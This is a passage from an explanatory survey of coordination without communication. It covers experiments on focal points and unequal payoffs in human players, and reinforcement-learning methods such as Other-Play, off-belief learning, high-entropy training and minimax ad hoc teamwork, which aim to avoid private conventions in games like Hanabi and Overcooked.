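| £5 each | 83% | 83% | 72% |
| £15 each | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| £0.50 and £0.60 | 54% | 46% | 50% |
| £5 and £6 | 50% | 42% | 50% |
| £15 and £18 | 46% | 54% | 50% |

Raising the prize to £15 made nearly everyone choose A when the payoffs were equal. With unequal payoffs, the size of the prize made no difference, and players did no better than if they had picked at random. The students who failed to coordinate over £15 and £18 were probably not careless, since similar people almost all worked out what to do when the payoffs were equal.

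Parravano and Poulsen consider their unequal games consistent with the levels explanation, because it predicts that stakes don't matter and predicts a match rate of 42%, not far from 50%. The choices in each role fit it less well. If 70% of players were at level 1, the share choosing A should be 30% in one role and 70% in the other. Across the three games, it was 50% among the unfavoured players and 47% among the favoured ones. An even split between level 1 and level 2 would produce those figures, but not the large differences between roles in the X and Y games.

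Parravano and Poulsen suggest that unequal payoffs may draw attention away from the label, or that players still notice the label but stop trusting their partner to act on it. Their experiment can't separate these possibilities. The difference matters to a player who does notice the label, because reminding both players of it might fix inattention but would not restore trust.

### When a third option is fair

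Two players who want different things may be able to agree on a compromise. Faillo and colleagues gave 126 students in Trento eighteen games with three options each, shown as circles on a screen. The players earned money only if they chose the same circle, and they saw no results until the end. Only the payoffs made any circle stand out.

In one game, a match pays A and B either 10 and 9, 9 and 10, or 9 and 8. The first two outcomes are mirror images, so a pair that aims for them will match only half the time and average 4.75 each. Team reasoners should therefore choose the unique option, which pays 9 and 8, just as they should in the games with four 10s and a single 9. Players at level 1 or above should never choose it, because they can always hope for more from another option. Only 5.6% of the students chose it, as the theory of levels predicts.

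Raising B's payoff from 8 to 9 in the third outcome changes neither prediction. But 69% of the students then chose it.

| Payoffs from matching on each option (A, B) | Third option, if players reason as a team | Third option, if players reason in levels | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 9), (9, 10), (9, 8) | everyone | nobody | 5.6% |
| (10, 9), (9, 10), (9, 9) | everyone | nobody | 69.0% |
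| (11, 9), (9, 11), (10, 10) | everyone | nobody | 88.9% |
| (12, 9), (9, 12), (11, 10) | everyone | nobody | 69.0% |
| (10, 10), (10, 10), (9, 9) | everyone | nobody | 13.5% |
| (10, 10), (10, 10), (11, 9) | everyone | about half | 17.5% |
| (11, 10), (10, 11), (12, 9) | everyone | about half | 19.8% |

Equality seems to explain much of what players choose. An option that pays both players the same attracts them when the alternatives are unequal. In the fourth game, most players chose the third option, which was unequal but less so than the others. When the third option is the most unequal, people avoid it even if it is the only one they could reliably agree on. Neither theory predicts the last two results.

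People may choose 9 and 9 over 10 and 9 because the equal outcome is easy to recognise as one to coordinate on. This is more plausible than aversion to inequality alone, which, as Faillo and colleagues point out, would require a player to prefer losing a euro to being a euro ahead. In a study by van Elten and Penczynski that Faillo and colleagues cite, players wrote messages recommending a choice to others, and very few mentioned that it is hard to agree on one of two mirror-image outcomes.

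The same student often behaved like a team reasoner in one game and like a level-1 or level-2 player in the next. People differed somewhat in how often they chose the third option, but they did not fall into distinct types. An agent's partner may therefore not be any one kind of reasoner, and the payoffs the partner faces are a better guide to how it will play.

An option that pays both players equally can attract people even when it pays considerably less in total. Crawford and colleagues also used games with three slices of a pie, one of which had a different colour. In one game, the coloured slice paid 5 to each player, and the other two paid 10 to one player and 5 to the other. If the players matched on either of those two slices, neither would earn less than on the coloured one. Yet 83% chose the coloured slice. In another game, the coloured slice paid 7 and 5, and the other two paid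 6 and 7 or the reverse. Only 7% chose the coloured slice, although its colour stood out just as much.

The colour may not have been necessary in the first case. Bett, Poulsen and Poulsen (2016), whose results Faillo and colleagues summarise, ran similar games without it. One option paid the two players 6 and 7, and another paid them 7 and 6. Everyone chose the third option when it paid each player 6.5 or 6, and 78% chose it when it paid each player only 5.

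### Dividing things on a table

Labels work better under conflict in the "tacit bargaining" games that Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui studied in 2013. Two players on opposite sides of a table separately claim discs that are worth money. Each keeps the discs they claimed, unless both claimed the same one, in which case neither gets anything. A disc's distance from each player doesn't affect its value, but it suggests who should take it.

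Suppose players A and B each claim one of two discs, a £5 disc near A and a £6 disc near B. If each takes the nearer disc, A gets £5 and B gets £6. If each takes the farther disc, A gets £6 and B gets £5. If only one player takes the nearer disc, they both claim the same disc and get nothing. The payoffs are the same as in the game with £5, £6 and the letters A and B, and "take what is near" is the salient option.

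Faillo and colleagues report that players of these games coordinated significantly better than chance even when their interests conflicted, which the explanation by levels does not predict. But they coordinated less well than when their interests matched, which team reasoning does not predict.

One likely reason the table makes a difference, even when the payoffs are the same, is that its cue shows who gets what. The letter X stands out, but it has nothing to do with whether A or B should have the extra pound. To follow it, the unfavoured player has to read a line that offers the partner more and accept it. On the table, the player takes the nearer disc, as people do with plates at dinner. The cue resembles a familiar rule about possession, and following it doesn't feel like giving in.

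This explanation is a conjecture, since the experiments differ in more than one respect, but it fits the skyscraper result. The Sears Tower was far more conspicuous than the AT&T Building, but its fame was no reason for one player to earn more than the other. A label may need to be relevant to the division, as well as easy to notice, to help players coordinate when their interests conflict.

### When one player is thought to reason further

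The theory of levels implies that a difference both players can see could help strangers coordinate even when they have no focal point. In the games with $6 or $10, a level-1 player insists on the outcome they prefer and a level-2 player gives way. Two players at the same level therefore never match, while a level-1 player and a level-2 player always match on the outcome that the level-1 player prefers.

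Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2022) tested a related idea in *Coordination and Sophistication*. They labelled participants as more or less sophisticated and told each player their partner's label. Players with different labels matched more often than players with the same label, usually on the outcome that favoured the less sophisticated player. A plausible explanation is that the less sophisticated player goes for the higher payoff without thinking much further, and the other player expects this and accepts the lower payoff.

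A rival explanation is that the labels worked as an ordinary focal point, for example through a custom of letting the weaker player have the larger share. Alaoui and colleagues tested simple explanations of this kind with a modified game and found evidence against them.

Being known as the better reasoner was thus a disadvantage within the pair, though both players gained from matching more often. The method also requires them to agree on who is the better reasoner. If each believes the other is the weaker reasoner, both give way and they fail to match.

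### When a label is still worth following

A small conflict hardly changes how confident a player needs to be. If a match pays the unfavoured player l on the salient option and h on the other, the salient option is better when the chance that the partner chooses it exceeds

h / (l + h).

With equal payoffs, a player should choose the label if the partner is more than 50% likely to choose it. For the player who earns less at the label, this threshold rises to 50.2% for payoffs of $100 and $101, 54.5% for $5 and $6, and 66.7% for $5 and $10. The extra dollar at the Sears Tower barely changes the threshold, so the label becomes a bad bet because the partner is much harder to predict. In the X and Y games, the chance that a favoured partner would choose X fell from 76% to 28% when the payoffs differed by ten cents.

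Knowing these figures would help a single player, but the better choice depends on the payoffs. Against the people who played for $5 and $5.10, an unfavoured player would have earned an average of $3.67 by choosing Y and $1.40 by choosing X. Against those who played for $5 and $6, X would have earned more, at $3.05 to $2.34. With $5 and $10, Y was better again, at $4.00 to $3.00. A favoured player who made the same calculation would choose X in the first and third games and Y in the second. Two players who both knew the figures and acted on them would therefore fail to coordinate in all three games.

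An agent that meets a stranger under these conditions should treat a label as strong evidence only if the payoffs are equal or the label also indicates who should get the larger share. It should look for an option that pays both players the same before it looks for one that only stands out. When the options were (10, 9), (9, 10) and (9, 9), choosing the equal one against the Trento students would have earned 6.2 on average, while choosing one's own favourite would have earned at most 3.1. But when the third option paid 9 and 8, choosing it would have earned A only about 0.5, because so few of the others chose it.

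## How can learning agents be trained not to depend on private conventions?

Human strangers bring names, habits and a sense of fairness to a coordination problem. A learning program may start with none of these, and it usually picks up its habits by practising with a copy of itself. But its designers can choose how it practises, so separate teams can look for a training method they could all use to produce agents that coordinate the first time they meet.

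### How self-play produces private codes

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every situation, by trying actions and shifting towards those that bring higher rewards. In self-play, one program controls all the players during training. This has produced superhuman play in chess and poker. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that all optimal policies in two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable. It therefore doesn't matter which one the training finds in those games, but it matters a great deal in coordination games.

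In the matching game with two options, left and right, an untrained program picks each about half the time, but never exactly half. If it picks left 51% of the time, left matches its copy 51% of the time and right 49%. Choosing left therefore earns slightly more reward, so the program shifts towards left, which increases the reward for left further, until both copies always choose it. A run that starts at 49% ends with both always choosing right. Training appears to have succeeded in each run because the copies always match, but programs from different runs match only half the time.

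Researchers detect such codes with cross-play. They train several pairs by the same method from different random starting points, then swap the partners. If the new pairs score much worse than the original ones, the agents were relying on a private convention. Hu and colleagues did this with ten self-play runs in Cat and Dog. The agents learned to signal with the lamp, and in cross-play they earned 10 in about half the pairings and lost 10 in the rest.

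### Hanabi

Much of this research uses the card game Hanabi, which *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed as a test for AI. Two to five players share one score. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, each with three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The players try to build a stack in each colour from 1 to 5, and earn a point for every card they add, up to 25.

Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in another player's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, which the players can win back by discarding or completing a stack. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card that doesn't fit, and the game ends if it loses all three.

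The players can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify every card they need to play. Good players therefore infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. If your partner points out a single red card for no obvious reason, you can probably play it. Pairs that train together can even give hints meanings that nobody else would guess.

Early learning programs for Hanabi depended on private conventions. *The Hanabi Challenge* found that they played reasonably well with the partners they had trained with but were unreliable with unfamiliar ones. Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* that agents trained through self-play cooperated badly with simple rule-based partners. Training with the rule-based partners didn't solve the problem, because the resulting agents did badly with copies of themselves.

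In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with one of the strongest self-play methods of the time. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners and 2.52 with partners from other training runs. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but a partner from another run took the hint to mean "play your second card".

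### Other-Play

Their remedy, Other-Play, scrambles the labels during training. The designers give the program a list of the game's symmetries, the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In every practice game, the program draws one at random and passes the partner's policy through it. If J is the average score of two policies, self-play looks for the highest J(π₁, π₂), while Other-Play looks for the highest average of

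J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all symmetries φ. A code that depends on particular labels now fails in most practice games, so the program has no reason to keep it.

The lever game shows the effect. Two players each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same one, they earn 1.0 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they earn nothing. Self-play settles on one of the nine, and separately trained agents then match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Under Other-Play, the relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers, so an agent that always pulls the third lever meets a partner who is equally likely to pull any of the nine. If q is the chance of pulling the 0.9 lever, the average score is

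0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9.

The expected payoff is 0.11 if the program never pulls the 0.9 lever (q = 0) and 0.9 if it always does (q = 1), and no value of q in between gives more than 0.9. The program therefore learns to pull the 0.9 lever, which a program trained by ordinary self-play would never choose.

A team reasoner would also choose the 0.9 lever. That choice is good only if the partner's designers used the same method. With a partner trained by ordinary self-play, the 0.9 lever never matches, while any other lever has a one-in-nine chance of matching.

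In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play with and without a side task in which the program predicts whether each of its cards is ready to play or safe to discard.

| Training | Score with own partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
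| Other-Play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play raised the cross-play score by almost 13 points and hardly lowered the self-play score. Card prediction alone raised the cross-play score even more, apparently because it encouraged agents to act on what they knew about their cards. Other-Play removes only codes that treat the colours differently. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours leaves that code intact.

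Hu and colleagues also tested their best Other-Play agent with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with it and one with a leading self-play agent. Pairs with the Other-Play agent scored 15.75 on average and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 and 85% for pairs with the self-play agent. Pairs that lost all their lives kept their points, although the published rules would give them zero. On identical deals, the Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 cases and tied in two.

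The test was small, but the difference is large. It also shows that cross-play scores between programs don't fully predict how well an agent will play with people. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but did badly with the club members.

### Learning the symmetries

Other-Play needs a list of symmetries, and finding them automatically can be infeasible in a large game. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, let the program learn a broader kind of symmetry. It first trains several good policies by self-play, then searches for relabellings that turn them into other policies with about the same score. These relabellings need not leave the rules unchanged. In the paper's smallest example, matching on one option gives a reward immediately, and matching on the other gives the same reward later.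 The rules treat the two options differently, but a pair could just as well settle on either, so two pairs may choose differently.

In Hanabi, the self-play agents averaged 4.02 in cross-play. Other-Play raised this to 8.61 with the 120 colour rearrangements and to 21.64 with 11 learned relabellings. All three groups scored about 24 with their own partners. The method did less well in Overcooked V2, a cooking game, where the cross-play score rose from 6.7 to 15.8 but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores narrowed mainly because the agents did worse with their own partners.

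### When several best policies remain

Other-Play can fail even when the program knows every symmetry. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a two-round game in which two players each pull one of two levers. In each round, the players gain 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 otherwise. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

With the labels scrambled, the first round is a coin toss worth 0 on average. If the players miss, the second round is another coin toss. If they match, they can use the precedent in two ways: both can repeat their choice, or both can switch. Either plan earns

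1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5

on average, and Other-Play has no reason to prefer one. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they lose 1 after every successful first round and average −0.5. Goyal and Janssen had raised the same difficulty about people who match at a restaurant and must decide whether to return or alternate. Treutlein and colleagues' programs learned both plans in different runs. They suspect that ties of this kind, and not only imperfect training, explain why Other-Play alone left a gap of more than 8 points in Hanabi.

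Designers could agree on a tie-break. In one version, each designer trains up to 32 policies, scores them with a shared function and keeps the highest-scoring one. The function is a neural network with fixed random weights. Its input is a record of each game that doesn't depend on labels, with the first action to appear written as 0, the next new one as 1, and so on. This brought cross-play scores close to the best possible. Treutlein and colleagues also proved that Other-Play with a suitable tie-break is optimal for designers who share no labels.

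Treutlein and colleagues took this as a sign that the problem needed restating. A random scoring function is itself an arbitrary convention, much like the structural conventions that solve win-lose games. A shared preference for simple policies would be less arbitrary, and would favour repeating over switching. Sometimes, though, none of the tied policies is sensible. In another of their games, one player has an unrelated extra task in a later round. The program can use that task to tell the players apart, so it learns that after a miss one particular player should change levers while the other stays, even though the extra task gives no reason to choose either player to move. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to randomise, although randomising earns less than the learned policy if everyone shares the tie-break.

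They propose that designers should share only high-level ideas about training, not code, parameters or random numbers, and concede that the line between these is vague. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether Other-Play still works when such details differ. They built 22 versions that differed in features such as the type of network and the learning schedule, and discarded 11 that played badly even with their own partners. In a cooperative game called Yokai, the remaining agents averaged 4.89 in cross-play within a version and 4.85 between versions, which suggests that small technical differences do little harm. But one team built all the versions, so the test doesn't measure how differently separate teams would interpret the same idea.

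### Taking actions at face value

In 2021, Hu and colleagues proposed off-belief learning, which doesn't need a list of symmetries. It changes what an agent infers from its partner's behaviour. The agent assumes that a fixed base policy chose every past action and that the policy being trained will choose every future one.

At the first level, the base policy acts at random. A random choice doesn't depend on what the partner knows, so you learn only what the action directly reveals. If your partner tells you that a card is green, you learn that it is green, but you don't conclude that you should play it.

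In Cat and Dog, this leads to revealing:

1. Bob sees the lamp on. A random Alice would light it as often for a dog as for a cat, so guessing is worth 0 on average. Bob declines, and the pair get 0.5.
2. Alice expects this response, so the lamp is worth 0.5 to her and quitting is worth 1.
3. If Alice removes the wall, Bob sees the animal, whatever her reasons were. He names it, and the pair get 5.
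4. Alice therefore removes the wall.

Hu and colleagues found that separately trained agents all did this and earned 5, with their own partners and with each other's.

The method works only because it treats the past and the future differently. A level-1 player in an ordinary cognitive hierarchy assumes that the partner acted at random in the past and will do so in the future. If Bob is equally likely to name a cat, name a dog or decline, removing the wall is worth −5 + (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3, or about −4.8, so Alice quits. When Hu and colleagues trained such a hierarchy, the level-1 agents quit, and agents at higher levels went straight to arbitrary lamp codes.

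Hu and colleagues prove that a given base policy leads to exactly one trained policy. The last player to move has fixed beliefs about whatever is hidden, and so faces an ordinary decision without any need to coordinate. The player before can work out the last player's response, and so on back to the start. To deal with ties, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(Q / T),

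where Q is the action's expected payoff under these assumptions and T is a small constant. Equally good actions then get equal chances, so no run can favour one of them by accident.

### How conventions return, level by level

An agent that infers nothing from its partner's choices wastes information. Off-belief learning can recover some of that information by repeating the training in levels, with each level using the previous level's policy as its base.

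In Cat and Dog this should change nothing, because a level-1 Alice has no more reason to light the lamp for a cat than for a dog. (In practice, Hu and colleagues' runs began to diverge at higher levels, as small errors about rarely used moves built up.) But suppose 60% of the animals are cats. A level-1 Bob learns nothing from the lamp, so he guesses "cat", which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Alice can therefore signal with the lamp, on or off, when she sees a cat, and remove the wall when she sees a dog. The pair then average 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. A level-2 Bob knows that a level-1 Alice plays this way, so he infers that any signal from the lamp means a cat. Every separately trained pair will arrive at this same meaning because it follows from the odds.

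In Hanabi, level-1 agents tend to give hints that help their partner, so a level-2 agent can treat a hint as evidence that the hinted card is useful. The last column of the table gives scores when paired with a program that Hu and colleagues trained to imitate people's games on an online platform.

| Training | Score with own partner | Score in cross-play | Score with imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
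| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Two players can therefore reach almost 21 points without any conventions. Level-1 agents already knew the colour and number of more than 60% of the cards they played. The higher levels added about three points and hardly widened the gap between self-play and cross-play.

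Conventions return in an order that suits some partners better than others. Hu and colleagues also paired their agents with two programs, one that signalled mainly by number and one that signalled mainly by colour. Between levels 2 and 4, the score with the colour program rose from 18.7 to 21.8, while the score with the number program fell from 16.0 to 14.5.

Agents that imitate people have since become a common substitute for human partners. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides a set of these agents as a standard test, because earlier researchers had kept theirs private.

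### Which useful conventions are missing?

*The Convention Gap* (2026) measures how much a player relies on conventions, which shows how close the levels come to human practice. For every card someone plays, it calculates the exact chance that the card fails, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Players who read more into hints fail less often than this predicts, and the difference is the measure of their reliance on conventions. The paper also notes that no theorem guarantees that the difference grows from one level to the next.

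*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) reports that the gap did grow in practice, from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. It was 26.2 points for people on an online platform, though they weren't strangers in the strict sense, since they belonged to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions.

People's advantage was greatest where a hint about one card carries a message about another. When they played a card just after a colour hint about a different card, they failed 61 percentage points less often than the literal content predicted, compared with 14 percentage points for level-5 agents. No level of agent came close to people here. People still averaged only 18.5 points per game, compared with 24.2 for the level-5 agents, so more conventions don't automatically mean a higher score.

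Fukushima and Puphal also blocked the agents from playing cards in situations where conventions mattered most. Blocking play in one situation at a time lowered the score only slightly, partly because the agents passed the information in other ways. These separate losses added up to 0.77 points, but blocking play in all the situations together lowered the score by 1.84 points.

Another limit of off-belief learning is that it needs players to take turns. Designers can put simultaneous moves in order and hide the first move from the second player, but this works poorly in the lever game. The second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, so each 1.0 lever is worth 0.1 and the 0.9 lever only 0.09. The second player then picks one of the nine 1.0 levers at random, and the first can do no better than to pick one of them too. They match one time in nine, and higher levels of off-belief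 learning don't help, whereas Other-Play solves the game at once.

### More randomness during training

A much simpler change, increasing the bonus for entropy, also works surprisingly well. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and many learning programs receive a small bonus for it to keep them exploring. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found that a larger bonus can stop private codes from forming. One of their examples has three actions, and both players get the payoff shown.

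| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Action 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In self-play, both players learn to choose action 1 or both learn to choose action 2, for a payoff of 2. Agents from different training runs average 0 when paired, because they get 2 half the time and lose 2 the other half. Action 3 always gives 1, so it is the best choice with an unknown partner.

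Suppose a program's copy plays action 1 slightly more often than action 2, by a margin d. Action 1 is then worth 4d more than action 2. With an entropy bonus of weight α, the program learns to play each action in proportion to exp(value/α). It therefore also favours action 1, by a margin of about 4pd/α, where p is the chance of each of the first two actions. If this margin is larger than d, the preference grows until the pair has a private code, and if it is smaller, the preference dies out. The threshold is α = 4p, or about 1.1. This agrees with Forkel and colleagues' experiments, in which the codes disappeared at a value of α between 1.0 and 1.2.

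Such an agent still plays actions 1 and 2 about 27% of the time each. After training, the designers make it always take its most likely action, which is action 3.

Forkel and colleagues prove that every cooperative game of this general type has such a threshold. Above it, an idealised learner that follows the exact direction of improvement reaches the same policy from any starting point, and that policy treats symmetric options alike. They first claimed this also for learners that take noisy steps, as real ones do, but found a mistake in that part of the proof. They still expect the claim to be true.

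In Hanabi they used a standard learning method and changed only the weight of the bonus.

| Players | Low bonus: own partners | Low bonus: cross-play | High bonus: own partners | High bonus: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the cross-play score was slightly higher than the 24.30 that Forkel and colleagues got from six levels of off-belief learning. Training took roughly a sixth of the computing time, and nobody had to list any symmetries. The earlier failures of self-play in Hanabi were therefore due in good part to one setting that designers had kept low. But these scores are for agents paired with others trained in the same way, so they don't measure how well the agents would play with people.

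The randomness can also stop agents from learning a good plan that needs a reliable partner. In Forkel and colleagues' version of Cat and Dog, removing the wall carries a penalty of either 3 or 8. With a penalty of 8, removing it earns Alice 2 if Bob names the right animal, compared with 1 for quitting, so she should remove it only if he is right more than 95% of the time. When there is enough randomness in training to prevent lamp codes, Bob is right less often than that, and Alice learns to quit. With a penalty of 3, removing the wall is worthwhile even if Bob makes more mistakes, and Alice learns to do it. The method also failed in Yokai, where the codes disappeared only once the bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn to play.

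### Agreeing during play

Removing arbitrary codes doesn't help when several options remain equally good and the players must still pick one. People often work out which to choose during the game, for example by watching where the other person looks. Hu and colleagues noted in 2021 that off-belief learning can't form conventions this way.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) presents MATE, a method meant to give agents a similar ability. Each agent's network computes an attention map, which records how much weight the network gives to each part of the scene. MATE adds to Other-Play by giving each agent its partner's latest map and rewarding it during training for attending to the objects that its partner will attend to next. Attention to empty background doesn't count, because two agents could turn that into another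 private code.

The simplest test is a matching game with five cards. The agents have seven steps to attend to cards before each makes a private choice. Agents trained by self-play matched every time with their own partners, but in cross-play they matched only one time in five, the rate expected by chance. Other-Play and high-entropy training did no better in cross-play, which is unsurprising because those agents could not observe each other. MATE agents matched 87% of the time with their own partners and 82% in cross-play.

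A fairer comparison is with versions of MATE that lacked one component. Agents that received each other's maps but weren't trained to focus on objects stayed at chance, as did agents trained without the scrambled labels, so sharing maps was not enough by itself. But 82% after seven steps is still well short of what is possible, since players who see each other's choices can be certain of matching on one of five options by the third round.

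The results in larger games were more modest. In a foraging task where two agents must collect each apple together, MATE scored 0.45 in cross-play, compared with 0.23 for self-play. In Overcooked V2, MATE scored 132 in cross-play, compared with 125 for high-entropy training, 117 for Other-Play and 104 for self-play. The margins of error are wide enough that MATE's lead over high-entropy training may be due to chance.

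MATE also relaxes the original problem by giving the players a communication channel. Agents from separate designers could use it only if they shared their attention maps in a common format. A person has no such map to send, and Benintendi and colleagues haven't yet tested whether their agents could follow a human gaze instead.

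## Does preparing for many possible partners make an agent robust?

Other-Play and off-belief learning produce agents with few arbitrary habits. Those agents do well with partners trained with the same method, but many partners will have habits of their own. Another approach is to train an agent to cope with whatever conventions its partners use.

Researchers call this problem ad hoc teamwork, which Peter Stone and colleagues described in 2010 as collaboration without pre-coordination. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) lists three standard assumptions: the agent has arranged no strategy with its teammates in advance, it can't control them, and they share its goal at least in part. The partners may come from anywhere, so the designer can't assume a shared training rule.

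### Learning a best reply to a pool of partners

Designers usually train a varied pool of partners and freeze them. They then train a new agent, drawing a partner at random from the pool for each game, so the agent learns whatever strategy scores highest on average with these partners.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to vary the pool of training partners. Fictitious Co-Play (2021) takes partners from several self-play runs and from different stages of each run, so the pool includes beginners. Maximum-entropy training rewards the pool for spreading its choices widely. Other methods make partners act at random some of the time, or train the agent in many different environments.

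In Cat and Dog, what an agent learns depends on its pool of training partners. An agent might train as Alice with many Bobs, each of whom reads the lamp in one of the two possible ways. If the Bobs are evenly split, using the lamp earns 0 on average, so the agent learns to reveal the animal for 5. If more than 75% of them read "on" as "cat", it learns to signal with the lamp. The pool serves as Alice's estimate of Bob's code, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the designer guessed what real partners would do.

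### Average, worst case or regret?

A designer can aim for something other than the highest average. Suppose a designer has three policies for an agent that cooks soup with a partner, and expects three kinds of partner. The first kind takes ingredients that the agent leaves on a counter, the second ignores the counter and cooks alone, and the third stands in front of the stove. The table shows how many soups are delivered under each policy with each kind of partner. A policy's regret with a partner is how many fewer soups are delivered than under the best of the three policies for that partner.

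| Agent's policy | Partner uses the counter | Partner ignores the counter | Partner blocks the stove | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes ingredients | 20 | 2 | 0 | 7.3 | 0 | 8 |
| Does some of both | 14 | 6 | 0 | 6.7 | 0 | 6 |
| Cooks alone | 5 | 10 | 1 | 5.3 | 1 | 15 |

The best policy depends on the aim. Passing ingredients has the highest average, cooking alone has the best worst case, and doing some of both has the smallest regret.

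The worst case depends entirely on the partner who blocks the stove. Maximin favors cooking alone because it delivers one soup with that partner instead of none, though it gives up 15 soups with a partner who uses the counter. Without the blocker, doing some of both would have the best worst case, at 6 soups. If every policy delivered 0 soups with the blocker, maximin would not favor any of the three.

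The blocker hardly affects regret, because no policy could have done much better with that partner. But regret can give too much weight to a partner with whom the choice of policy makes a large difference. If passing ingredients delivered 40 soups with a partner who uses the counter, it would become the policy with the smallest regret, however rare such partners were.

### Training with the hardest mix of partners

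Villin and colleagues treat training as a game between the agent, which chooses a policy π, and nature, which chooses the probability β(σ) of meeting each partner σ. If U(π, σ) is the average score of π with σ, the agent looks for

max over π of min over β of Σ β(σ) U(π, σ).

The program starts by giving every partner equal probability. As the agent trains on the current mix, the program repeatedly raises the probability of partners with whom the agent scores badly. In the regret version, it raises the probability of partners with whom the agent's score falls furthest short of the best reply's. This version takes more computation, because the designers have to estimate the best achievable score with every partner.

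A policy that solves this game has the highest possible worst-case score over the partners in the pool. Villin and colleagues tested this in three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays each player 4, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. They trained agents with nine simple partners, including one that always cooperates and one that always defects.

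| Aim of training | Average score | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Highest worst case | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Smallest regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |
| Self-play, for comparison | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 |

Each agent did best on its own objective. The worst-case agent mostly defects because its training concentrated on the partner who always defects, from whom no agent can earn more than 3. It never learned how to play with a cooperative partner. Two copies that defect throughout earn 3 each when they could have earned 12, and the difference matches the regret of 9.

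Villin and colleagues assume that the pool contains no partner with whom every policy scores the same. This assumption allows a constant defector, since an agent that cooperates with it gets 0 instead of 3, but the defector still distorted the training. A designer who wants good worst-case performance therefore has to think about which partners to include in the pool.

There is also a guarantee for partners outside the pool, provided that each resembles some partner inside it. The worst-case score then falls by less than

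ε × T² × r / 2,

where ε limits how much the two partners' action probabilities differ, T is the number of steps and r is the largest reward in one step. In the Prisoner's Dilemma test, ε was 0.5, T was 3 and r was 5, so the score could fall by up to 11.25. The agent was sure of only 3 to begin with, so the formula promises nothing here, and it gets weaker as games get longer. The agent did much better than the formula requires. With 512 altered versions of the training partners, its worst score was still 3.00.

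The second test was a version of Overcooked, a game where two cooks share a small kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup. The partners differed in how much weight they gave to each other's rewards and how strongly they avoided losses. Villin and colleagues then made new partners using the same procedure with a different random starting point.

| Aim of training | Average, training partners | Worst case, training partners | Average, new partners | Worst case, new partners |
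|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 210 | 97 | 151 | 34 |
| Highest worst case | 267 | 225 | 196 | 66 |
| Smallest regret | 232 | 144 | 172 | 65 |
| Self-play, for comparison | 125 | 16 | 117 | 7 |

The worst-case agent also had the highest average score with its training partners, even though another agent was trained to maximize that average. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mix of partners worked like a curriculum and helped the agent learn faster. The result is good evidence for the training method, but weaker evidence that agents should train for the worst case. The agent's worst score also fell from about eleven soups with its training partners to about three with new ones.

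### Partners who have to take a detour

A large pool of training partners can still miss the habits that matter. Kang and colleagues create variety by penalizing partners for getting near a chosen state of the game, such as standing in a certain part of the kitchen. Each partner is still rewarded for delivering soups, so it finds another sensible way to do it. Penalizing a different state produces a different habit.

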